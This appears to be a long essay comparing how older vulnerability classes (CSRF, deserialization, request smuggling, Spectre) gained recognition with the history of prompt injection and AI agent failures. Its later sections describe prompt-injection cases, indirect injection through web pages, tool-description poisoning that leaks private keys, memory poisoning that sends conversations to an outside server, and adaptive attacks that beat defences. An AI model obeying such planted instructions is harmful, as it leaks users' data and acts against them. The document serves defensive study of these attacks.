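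For years, few people paid attention to cross-site request forgery. Shiflett (2005), in *Session Riding*, quotes a paper complaining that developers and security specialists had neglected the issue and that the OWASP Top Ten left it out. The paper proposed calling it "session riding". Burns (2005), in *Cross Site Reference Forgery*, preferred a third name, and by November 2006 Shiflett (2006), in *Stealing Saved Passwords*, had counted four alternatives to Watkins's term.

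Counts of reported flaws did not show how common cross-site request forgery (CSRF) was. Christey found 16 CSRF entries among 16,192 in CVE from 2001 to 2006, compared with 296 for format strings. The CSRF count was most likely so low because hardly anyone was looking for the flaw. OWASP still put the class on its list in 2007, although it later recalled that "there was no data for it. At all" (OWASP, 2017). *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Zeller and Felten, 2008) described a hole at the New York Times, which the newspaper then fixed.

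Ruby on Rails included the secret code in new applications from version 2.0 (December 2007), and Django did so from version 1.2 (May 2010). SecurityWeek reports that by 2017 testers were finding CSRF in fewer than 5% of applications, and OWASP dropped it from the list. Willison (2018), in *6th August 2018*, took this as evidence that defaults matter.

Browser makers were slower. *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2008), a summary of research at Stanford, reported from 283,945 advertisement views that networks often removed the Referer header for privacy. It proposed a less revealing replacement called Origin. Chrome did not begin to withhold cookies from most requests that start on another site, unless the receiving site asks for them, until February 2020. That was more than two years after OWASP had recorded the decline, so the change cannot explain it.

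The decline of CSRF was also uneven. In Dark Reading's *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns*, Jeremiah Grossman objected that CSRF was still common in older applications, which lacked the frameworks' protection. MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses ranks it third, though many of the vulnerability records behind that ranking also come from small WordPress add-ons.

### Unsafe deserialization

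Programs often turn an object in memory, such as a shopping basket, into bytes to store or send, and later rebuild the object from those bytes. Rebuilding can run code that belongs to the object's type. An attacker who supplies the bytes can choose which types the program rebuilds and chain pieces of code that are already installed, much as return-oriented programming does with fragments of machine code.

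CWE had an entry for unsafe deserialization, CWE-502, from its first release in July 2006. The text came from CLASP, one of the catalogue's source lists. By 2009 researchers were attacking deserialization in PHP, under the name "object injection". None of this had much effect on companies that used Java, which has had serialization since 1997.

In January 2015 Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence gave a conference talk on the problem and released ysoserial, a program that generates the malicious bytes. The response was still modest. On 6 November FoxGlove Security published working attacks on WebLogic, WebSphere, JBoss, Jenkins and OpenNMS, all using one very common library, Apache Commons Collections. Within days Oracle issued an alert for WebLogic, and the library's maintainers disabled the dangerous functions by default. The library's repair covered only that library, and researchers found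 other chains. Oracle's early repairs relied partly on lists of forbidden types, and attackers repeatedly found types missing from them.

OWASP added insecure deserialization to its Top 10 in November 2017. Java already had a general deserialization filter, but developers have to configure it for most uses. Microsoft went further in November 2024 by removing the working code of BinaryFormatter, its most dangerous deserializer, from its .NET 9 platform.

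### HTTP request smuggling

Large websites put a front-end server between visitors and the back-end servers that process their requests, and it may send many visitors' requests over one connection. Both servers must agree on where each request ends. HTTP offers two ways to indicate this, a total length or a series of marked chunks. If an attacker sends a request that uses both, and the two servers follow different ones, the leftover bytes become the start of the next visitor's request.

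Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin of Watchfire, a company that sold web security scanners, described and named HTTP request smuggling in June 2005, with worked examples against real products. CWE added it as CWE-444 in 2006. The revised HTTP standard of June 2014 warned about it by name and advised servers to treat a request with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header as an error.

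Most of the industry nevertheless regarded it as a curiosity until August 2019, when James Kettle of PortSwigger presented "HTTP Desync Attacks". Kettle had found a way to detect the flaw from delays in a server's replies, without disturbing other visitors, and had used it on live sites. One demonstration captured passwords from PayPal's login page. PortSwigger released a free scanner as an add-on to its testing software, and reports multiplied. Suppliers have since made many servers stricter by default, but the flaw has persisted because each fix covers one product, while the flaw arises when two products interpret the same request differently. Kettle was still finding new variants in 2025, and recommended abandoning the older version of HTTP for connections behind the front end.

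### Spectre, Meltdown and hardware in CWE

To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can time later reads to work out which memory the discarded instructions accessed. Meltdown uses this to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. Spectre causes the processor to make a wrong prediction while running another program, which leaks that program's secrets.

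Jann Horn of Google reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to processor makers in June 2017, and other researchers found them independently. The public announcement was on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned, because outsiders had begun to guess the reason for unusual changes to Linux. Names, papers, sample code and the first operating system repairs appeared within days. Meltdown could be repaired in the operating system, but one form of Spectre required changes to individual programs. Related flaws have continued to appear.

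The CWE catalogue was slower to cover these flaws. In March 2018 MITRE added CWE-1037, for cases where a processor's optimizations undo protections in software, with Spectre and Meltdown as its examples. CWE did not cover flaws in the hardware itself until version 4.0, released on 24 February 2020. An entry on traces left after discarded execution followed in October 2021. On 29 February 2024 CWE gained four entries that MITRE wrote with Intel and other companies, CWE-1420 to CWE-1423. They include a general entry for the whole class, now known as transient execution, and specific ones for its main causes.

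### The dates side by side

The table gives the date of each milestone and, in brackets, how many years after the first description it came. "By" means that the milestone came no later than that date.

| Class | First description | Settled name | Recipe or mass exploitation | First tool | CWE entry | Fix on by default | Standard or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows | Oct 1972 | By Nov 1996 (24.1) | Nov 1988 (16.1) | By Jan 1992 (19.3) | Jul 2006 (33.8) | May 2003 (30.6) | Dec 2004 (32.2) |
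| Cross-site scripting | About 1996 | Jan 2000 (4) | By Oct 2005 (9) | By May 2003 (7) | Jul 2006 (10) | Sep 2008 (12) | Dec 2004 (8) |
| SQL injection | Dec 1998 | Oct 2000 (1.8) | By Jan 2002 (3.1) | By May 2003 (4.4) | Jul 2006 (7.6) | Partial | Dec 2004 (6.0) |
| Format strings | Sep 1999 | By Jul 2000 (0.8) | Jun 2000 (0.8) | Jul 2000 (0.8) | Jul 2006 (6.8) | Nov 2005 (6.2) | Oct 2008 (9.1) |
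| Cross-site request forgery | 2000 | About 2007 (7) | Jun 2001 (1) | By Aug 2006 (6) | Jul 2006 (6) | Dec 2007 (7) | Oct 2008 (8) |
| Request smuggling | Jun 2005 | Jun 2005 (0) | Jun 2005 (0) | By Aug 2019 (14.2) | Jul 2006 (1.1) | Partial | Jun 2014 (9.0) |
| Unsafe deserialization | By Jul 2006 | By Nov 2017 (11.3) | Jan 2015 (8.5) | By Nov 2015 (9.3) | Jul 2006 (0) | Nov 2024, .NET only (18.3) | Nov 2017 (11.3) |
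| Spectre and Meltdown | Jan 2018 | Jan 2018 (0) | Jan 2018 (0) | Jan 2018 (0) | Feb 2024 (6.1) | Jan 2018, Meltdown only (0) | None known |

The table gives Purify, the slow debugging program, as the first tool for overflows because it could find the flaw; StackGuard came almost six years later. Most dates in the last column come from the payment card industry's security standard, whose first version also listed buffer overflows. Version 1.2 added CSRF. Later versions required companies to follow current guidance such as OWASP's, which is how deserialization came under the standard in 2017. The entry for format strings refers to CERT's 2008 secure coding standard for C.

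The arithmetic is simple. For format strings, counting from September 1999:

- first tool: July 2000 − September 1999 = 10 months, or 0.8 years
- fix on by default: November 2005 − September 1999 = 6 years 2 months, or 6.2 years
- CWE entry: July 2006 − September 1999 = 6 years 10 months, or 6.8 years

For buffer overflows, counting from October 1972:

- mass exploitation: November 1988 − October 1972 = 16 years 1 month, or 16.1 years
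- fix on by default: May 2003 − October 1972 = 30 years 7 months, or 30.6 years
- CWE entry: July 2006 − October 1972 = 33 years 9 months, or 33.8 years

Seven of the eight dates in the CWE column are the month when the catalogue adopted its first lists, so those lags measure only how old each class was by then. The zero lag for deserialization is also an artefact, because the catalogue entry is itself the earliest general description that can be dated with confidence.

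### What shortens a lag

Publishing instructions for an attack does not seem to be enough to make developers take a class of vulnerability seriously. Instructions for request smuggling and CSRF were public almost from the start, but developers largely ignored request smuggling for 14 years and CSRF for about five. Twillman's attack on ProFTPD gave complete instructions nine months before anyone treated format strings as a class. Interest in format strings, deserialization and request smuggling rose suddenly just after a working attack on products that many large organizations used. Buffer overflows fit this pattern less well, because the 1988 worm was such an attack and no general defence appeared for nine years.

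That history also suggests that mass exploitation isn't a necessary cause. So does CSRF, which frameworks began to block by default when CVE listed only a handful of examples. Spectre and Meltdown were repaired fastest of all, without any known mass attack. SQL injection is better evidence that exploitation has an effect, since vendors and governments gave it much more attention after 2008, but by then the rule against it was already more than three years old.

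Whether a class can be fixed centrally explains more. Makers of compilers, frameworks and operating systems could protect other people's programs from overflows, format string bugs, CSRF, Meltdown and much cross-site scripting, and widely used products now have default protections against all five. For SQL injection, deserialization and request smuggling, suppliers usually have to change one product at a time or break customers' code, and protection is still patchy.

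But a central fix can exist for years before it becomes a default. StackGuard appeared 5.4 years before the first default protection against overflows. FormatGuard was running on its makers' own machines in October 2000, 5.1 years before Visual Studio disabled `%n`. Watkins proposed one-time codes 6.5 years before Rails adopted them. These three delays are much closer together than the total lags, which range from 6 to 31 years. Most of the difference between the classes seems to have arisen before anyone had a workable fix, when few people were looking for one. The old flaws remained common even after defences became available. *Control Hijacking Attacks*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, counts overflows in 13 of 28 CERT advisories in 2003.

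Meltdown took months rather than years to repair. Researchers in Graz had already published a similar change to Linux in mid-2017 for another purpose, and the companies that could deploy the repair faced a serious risk to their business. On an unrepaired machine, one customer of a cloud provider might be able to read another's data. The database companies that dismissed SQL injection faced no comparable risk.

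Having a catalogue entry did little to speed up other responses to a class. Deserialization had an entry for more than eight years before ysoserial, and request smuggling had one for 13 years before Kettle's talk. Hardware makers repaired Meltdown while CWE had no hardware section. Attention to a class may often lead to its entry, rather than the reverse. Christey explained that the CVE project named a new type of flaw once people reported it often enough for the analysts to notice. An entry does come sooner when the catalogue already covers the domain. Request smuggling got one after 13 months, while transient execution got a general entry only after six years.

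The effect of security vendors' commercial interest is the hardest to judge. Companies that sold scanners publicized web flaws, and PortSwigger's tool clearly helped to revive request smuggling. But Watchfire had much the same commercial interest in 2005 and failed to get its customers to care about request smuggling. Every class in the table except buffer overflows appeared after security had become a business, so the table offers no good comparison.

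### How much eight cases can show

The five possible explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and eight classes can cover at most eight of those combinations. Several of the explanations also appeared at around the same time. By 2000 there were mailing lists, security companies, professional researchers and hundreds of millions of people online, and any of these could explain the shorter delays for the classes that followed buffer overflows.

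Different starting dates could change the ranking. Format strings look quick when the count begins with Twillman's messages. But in December 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues, who tested Unix programs by feeding them random characters, reported that a percent sign in a command could crash the C shell. They traced the crash to an error routine that used the command as a printing template. They were studying reliability and did not present the bug as a way to take control of a program. Counting from their paper adds almost nine years to every lag for format strings, so the first tool comes after 9.6 years instead of 0.8. Scut says the class became public in June 1999, three months before Twillman's messages, but cites no report.

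Spectre and Meltdown have the reverse problem, because their zeros leave out the seven months in which companies prepared repairs in private. The first default came about 0.6 years after Horn's report, which is still the shortest delay in the table. Anyone comparing a class that its discoverers kept secret with one that began as a mailing-list argument has to decide whether to count from the first private report or from public disclosure.

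No published study seems to measure recognition lags across classes. The nearest research measures how long individual flaws survive. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) found that flaws in open-source projects lasted more than four years on average between introduction and repair, with large differences between projects. These lifetimes differ from recognition lags because a flaw in a long-familiar class can survive for years in code that nobody has checked. A proper study of recognition would need a list of classes chosen regardless of fame, including some that were never named, and at least two people to date the milestones independently.

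## Prompt injection from 2022 to the present

Prompt injection became public in September 2022 and had a name almost immediately. MITRE added it to its catalogue of weaknesses 26 months later, sooner than it added most of the older classes. There is still no general fix. Developers can limit what an attacker gains from an injection, and some newer models resist simple attempts far better than earlier ones. But no widely used model reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only process.

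### Discovery and naming

A language model receives text, called a prompt, and continues it. In 2022 developers built products on OpenAI's model GPT-3 by writing an instruction, such as to translate something into French, and attaching whatever the user had typed. On 3 May Preamble, an American AI security company, emailed OpenAI to report that the user's text could override the developer's instruction. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026) reproduces the correspondence. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it.

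The flaw was already public by 22 September 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, had posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an instruction to ignore its directions and print "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 printed the phrase. He then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction in the text. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because the mistake looked the same as in SQL injection. In both, a program joined trusted and untrusted strings.

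Willison hoped the remedy would also be the same, with separate parameters for instructions and data, as in a parameterized query. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted the two separately and was still vulnerable. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he could beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". In April 2023 he added a note to his first post saying that separate parameters looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

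People began exploiting prompt injection publicly, on a small scale, the same week. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any message about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and post threats to overthrow the president.

September 2022 is the best starting date for the class. Preamble's researchers posted a paper on the problem early that month, a few days before Goodside's messages. Counting from the private report would add four months to every lag.

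### Indirect injection

At first the attacker and the user were the same person, so the harm seemed limited. A user who tricked a translation program into printing a joke did little harm to anyone else. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone else. If a model reads web pages, emails or files for a user, an attacker can plant instructions in them. The paper called this *indirect prompt injection*.

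One demonstration used Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on that page could control the chatbot even if the user couldn't see it. An attacker could also use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread an injection from one inbox to the next, and that an injection copied into a model's long-term memory could survive into later conversations.

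"Not What You've Signed Up For", a 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection, compared processing untrusted text with running untrusted code. The comparison explained the problem more generally than Goodside's examples had, and it made clear that the danger would grow as developers gave models more tools. Attacks on agents have since confirmed this.

The term "prompt injection" caught on, but writers used it to mean different things. Greshake and colleagues also applied it to getting around a model's content restrictions, which many writers now call jailbreaking and treat as a separate problem. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) chose not to distinguish direct from indirect injection in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

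### From the name to a catalogue entry

In August 2023, 11 months after the term "prompt injection" appeared, OWASP published its first list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top. Developers could already get tools such as Rebuff, an open-source program released in May 2023 that tried to detect injected text.

MITRE took longer to add prompt injection to its catalogue of weaknesses. A contributor sent it a proposal on 27 March 2023, only six months after the name appeared, according to the history in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the catalogue's data kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A second proposal followed in August. On 21 June 2024, Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian sent the submission that became CWE-1427. In July MITRE added an example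 of prompt injection to its existing entry for command injection, and on 19 November it published CWE-1427, the only new weakness in that version of the catalogue according to MITRE's list of changes.

| Milestone | Date | Years after September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled name | September 2022 | 0 |
| Recipe or mass exploitation | September 2022 | 0 |
| First tool | By May 2023 | 0.7 |
| CWE entry | November 2024 | 2.2 |
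| Fix on by default | Partial | – |
| Standard or rule | April 2025 | 2.6 |

Prompt injection got an entry in MITRE's catalogue 26 months after it was named and almost 20 months after the earliest credited proposal. Request smuggling got its entry faster, when MITRE was still building the catalogue, and transient execution took far longer. MITRE's AI working group discussed the prompt injection entry in several meetings, which may explain part of the delay.

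### The CWE-1427 entry

MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. The entry lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate, "attack-oriented" term, as CWE also does with "SQL injection". MITRE places the entry directly under command injection, the weakness behind the phf flaw of 1996.

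Because of that position in the catalogue, the entry includes some advice that fits prompt injection badly. MITRE rates sanitizing input as "High" in effectiveness, provided that it excludes "misleading or dangerous characters", and rates writing prompts that separate the user's text from the developer's as only "Moderate". But MITRE also explains in the same entry that attackers can write malicious instructions in plain human language. A request to forward somebody's email contains no dangerous characters, so a filter that removes them would not stop it.

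Sanitizing works in MITRE's first example, as it stood in early 2026. A program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a demand for pirate verse about parrots to one of the identifiers. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works only because the identifiers have a rigid format. A program that summarizes emails has to accept free-form text, so it cannot restrict its input this way.

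The second example gives a joke-telling agent a secret token. MITRE's first repair adds a sentence telling the model to refuse any request about the token, and the entry claims that this significantly mitigates the risk. Goodside had tried a similar warning on GPT-3 in 2022, and it failed. The entry's further suggestion, to keep the secret out of the prompt altogether, is much better. (MITRE revised the examples in October 2026. CIRCL's copy shows no change to the effectiveness ratings up to then.)

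According to the instructions for people who label CVE records, an entry other than CWE-1427 may be needed for jailbreaking, or when a program builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The instructions don't name that other entry, and analysts often use CWE-1427 for indirect injection, the most dangerous form of the attack, anyway. One record from November 2026, for a coding agent called DeepSeek-Reasonix, lists both CWE-1427 and an older entry about accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

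MITRE seems aware that the question is unsettled. In April 2026 it published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 entries, only four of them specific to AI. In a note there, MITRE concedes that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that allow them. It also argues that the division between control and data matters less than AI researchers tend to think, because CWE describes insecure behaviour whatever its cause. This approach works for a catalogue, but a developer who has to prevent the behaviour still needs to know its cause.

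### What 29 records can show

An early CVE record with the new label describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let an attacker steal the contents of a private discussion. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* dates the record 13 February 2025. An older copy of the list of records with this label, held at GCVE, had 19 records, the newest dated 15 October 2026. CIRCL's copy had 29 by mid-November, so the total rose by about half in roughly a month.

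Some of these flaws are severe. Vibe-Trading, an open-source financial agent, would run shell commands with full privileges if somebody planted instructions in a document or web page that it read. Companies such as Amazon and GitLab use the entry, as do specialist firms that catalogue other people's products.

The total is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component* lists a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw among 9,716 records of general injection, a label MITRE discourages. Organizations also disagree about whether a prompt injection should get a CVE identifier. Other flaws seem to be filed as prompt injection by mistake. The 17 records on vuln.today's page for CWE-1427, the prompt injection entry, include a Johnson Controls installer that can be made to load the wrong file, which has no obvious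 connection with language models. Somebody probably meant CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths, and typed an extra digit.

Low early counts are also normal. SQL injection had only a handful of CVE entries in the year after it got its name.

### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published the best-known argument for treating prompt injection as a problem without a complete cure, written by David C. It starts with an attack that looks like SQL injection. A recruiter asks a model to score job applicants' CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

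A database handles commands and values differently, which is why parameterized queries work. A language model instead turns everything in the prompt, including the developer's instruction and the CV, into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the token most likely to come next. Developers can label the CV as data, and model makers can train a model to give such text less weight. Both measures change how likely the model is to follow the hidden sentence, but neither makes it impossible.

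David C therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, the kind of program exploited in cross-site request forgery, but on his account they can only limit what a model has the power to do. Developers should assume that an attacker who controls some of the model's input can use any tool the model can use. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more privileges than the strangers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the job may not suit a language model.

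The argument is strong against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam drew a similar conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, where he compared agents to employees whom an outsider can manipulate.

The claim that language models have no boundary between instructions and data is weaker as a prediction about all future models than as a description of current ones. Ordinary computers had no such boundary either until engineers added non-executable memory. Something comparable may be possible for language models, though nobody has yet built it into a widely used model. David C makes the more limited claim that current models have no boundary and that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be as fixable as SQL injection.

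### Putting the boundary outside the model

The software around a model might keep instructions and data apart even if the model cannot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

The simplest design lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service agent of this kind could send someone a link to their last order, but it couldn't read the order and discuss it. In another design, a separate model reads each document and answers only "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is an invoice. The worst a malicious document can then cause is a wrong answer, such as being misfiled as an invoice.

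More flexible designs have the agent write a plan before it reads anything. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant writes a short program:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message = reader("Tidy this up", schedule)
email.send(message, to=boss)
```

Here `reader` is a second model that can process text but has no tools. Anyone who can add an entry to the calendar can plant an instruction in it, but the program already fixes which tools will run, in what order, and who gets the email. This is close to a parameterized query but protects less completely, because the planted text could still change what the email says.

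CaMeL, designed by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich in 2025, develops this idea furthest. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that a planning model receives only the user's request and writes the program, while a quarantined model handles untrusted data and cannot influence which steps run. Ordinary software, which prompts cannot manipulate, executes the program, tracks where each value came from, and can block a tool call, such as one that would send private data to a stranger. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

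This answers part of the NCSC's argument. The model can still be confused, but the system around it can guarantee that certain things will not happen. David C recommends both CaMeL and the six designs. They do not solve the problem for general-purpose agents, which are supposed to decide what to do next from what they have just read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

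### Measured security and its cost

Many defences seemed effective because researchers had tested them against the same few hand-written attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an attack that adapts. Over six rounds, a second language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate as feedback, and tries again. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against four of the defences on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

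| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard, which had appeared perfect, stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

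Restricting actions worked better. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Some of ROPE's developers also built the benchmark, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

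*Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls CaMeL's cost "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will fall as models get better at planning and writing code. The two assessments are compatible, since Ma and colleagues ran their main tests on small, cheap models, which may be worse at writing a correct program in advance.

The risk also depends on how much of the task the user leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into those that specify everything, those that leave details, such as an amount, to be read from a file, and those that let outside content determine the action, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. In the to-do-list case, the user has asked the agent to follow instructions from a web page, so an attacker's instruction can look like any other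 item on the list, and no filter can recognize it by its wording. Progent and DRIFT stay safe on many such tasks by allowing the agent only to read, which often prevents it from doing what the user wanted.

*INFUSE* (October 2026) tested defences on agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Neither Progent nor a control based on CaMeL's main principle measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. These were adaptations for the shell, not the complete systems, so the result does not refute CaMeL, but it suggests that restrictions work best when each tool does one narrow thing. A shell command can do almost anything, which makes it hard to write a rule that blocks harmful commands and allows useful ones.

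### More resistant models

The only added defence that helped measurably in *INFUSE* was Meta SecAlign, a set of Llama models trained to ignore instructions in data. Such training is also the closest thing to a fix that developers get by default. OpenAI first applied this kind of training to GPT-4o mini in July 2024, teaching the model to rank the developer's instructions above other text. The AutoDojo results show that the model remained easy to attack.

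Later models resist prompt injection better. The fixed attack in AutoDojo succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed. Ma and colleagues warn that such a low rate makes any added defence look more effective than it is, and that it is weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks written for it. They also cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with ample computing power and full knowledge of the defences bypassed many published ones more than 90% of the time.

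Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, in one demanding test, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63.0%. Attempts are clearly not independent, and some attacks seem to fail however often the attacker varies them, but repeated attempts still turned a small risk into a large one. An agent that reads thousands of emails a day gives attackers many attempts. The results support David C's distinction between reducing a risk and removing it.

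### Standards

In April 2025, the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It grew out of a British code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. It cites indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security requirements. One requirement is that an AI system connected to other systems should have only the permissions it needs. David C arranged the NCSC's advice to match the document.

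In January 2026 ETSI announced a successor, EN 304 223, which turned the specification into a European Standard with the approval of national standards bodies. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Prompt injection has no remedy as exact as a parameterized query, so a developer can comply with both documents and still have an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email.

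OWASP's third list for language model applications, published on 4 August 2026, again ranks prompt injection first. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) reports that it did so despite relatively few recorded incidents. OWASP had once ranked cross-site request forgery with no data at all. "Excessive agency", meaning that an AI system can do more than its task requires, is now third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. This ranking fits the NCSC's advice to limit what a confused model can do.

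### The older classes at the same age

By December 2026, prompt injection had been public for four years and three months. After the same amount of time, SQL injection had a name and detailed public instructions but no industry rule against it, and cross-site scripting had only just been named. Prompt injection already had a name, tools, a catalogue entry and a standard, so the early steps came faster, helped by institutions that did not exist in the 1990s.

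Prompt injection has no default fix, but of the eight older classes compared earlier, only Meltdown had one by the same age. The time elapsed is therefore weak evidence on its own that prompt injection is harder to fix than the older classes.

The defences available for each vulnerability are better evidence. SQL injection and cross-site request forgery each had a sound fix from the start, but developers were slow to use it. The known designs that give firm guarantees against prompt injection remove some of the freedom that makes a general-purpose agent useful. The nearest precedent is the buffer overflow, which had no practical general defence for its first 25 years.

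## Failures specific to AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot print a silly phrase can make an agent forward somebody's email or run a program. Agents also do harm when nobody has attacked them. Microsoft, OWASP, MITRE and NIST have worked on describing these failures since the start of 2025. They mostly agree about what goes wrong but disagree about how much of it is new. Microsoft thinks several of the failures had no equivalent before agents, while MITRE traces many reported AI flaws to ordinary software mistakes.

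### What an agent adds to a chatbot

An AI agent is software that runs a model in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next step. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text, and a person decides what to do with it.

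Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the model uses to determine when the tool is needed. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An agent may also have a memory, usually notes that it can look up in later conversations. The agent often holds passwords or access tokens that let it act as its user, and it may pass parts of a job to other agents.

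Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) counts 99 CVE entries for MCP-related software in 2025. It also describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. An audit soon after the launch found 512 vulnerabilities. Within a week, more than 1,800 installations were leaking access keys, and OpenClaw's marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of them password stealers disguised as trading bots.

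### Instructions in tool descriptions

In April 2025 the Swiss company Invariant Labs published an attack it called *tool poisoning*. Its example was a tool for adding two numbers, which looked to the user like an ordinary calculator. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read a private key from the user's computer and then pass it to the tool as an extra input.

The model receives the descriptions of all its tools when the agent starts work, so a malicious description can take effect even if nobody uses that tool. For example, it can contain an instruction to send a copy of every email to a certain address, which the model may then follow using a trustworthy mail tool from another supplier. A supplier can also change a description after the user has approved it.

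Malware scanners are little help against harmful instructions in a tool's description, because they look for malicious code and the instructions are ordinary sentences. Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions as code by checking who supplied them, searching them for hidden instructions, and locking the version so that they cannot change unnoticed.

### Corrupted memory

An attacker who gets one false note into an agent's memory can influence every later conversation that uses the note. Greshake and colleagues warned of this in February 2023. In September 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT, using a web page to plant instructions in its memory. The instructions made ChatGPT send the user's later conversations to an outside server.

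As in stored cross-site scripting, an attacker who plants a false memory in an AI agent doesn't need to be present when it takes effect. A website owner can search a database for script tags, but a false memory may be harder to find because it can look like any other note, such as one giving a supplier's new bank details.

Promptfoo's *Persistent Agent Memory Poisoning and Incomplete Repair* summarizes a test of how long malicious notes last in an agent's memory. The test, MemSecBench, follows 310 cases from the entry of a malicious note to an attempt to remove it without losing the harmless ones. It covers 24 configurations, which combine two agent frameworks, four memory systems and three models. The malicious notes persisted in 84.2% of cases. These were controlled tests with artificial records, so the figure is weak evidence of how often attackers manage to plant a note.

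Microsoft reports that its red team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws, often planted false memories in agents through prompt injection. The team also found a short-lived version, in which text from early in a long session biases what the agent does many steps later. No single step looked suspicious, so catching it would have required checking the whole session, which most of the systems did not do.

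### Misuse of a user's authority

An employee's agent can open the employee's files. If the agent reads text supplied by a stranger who has no access to those files, it may fetch them for the stranger. This is the same confused deputy problem as in cross-site request forgery.

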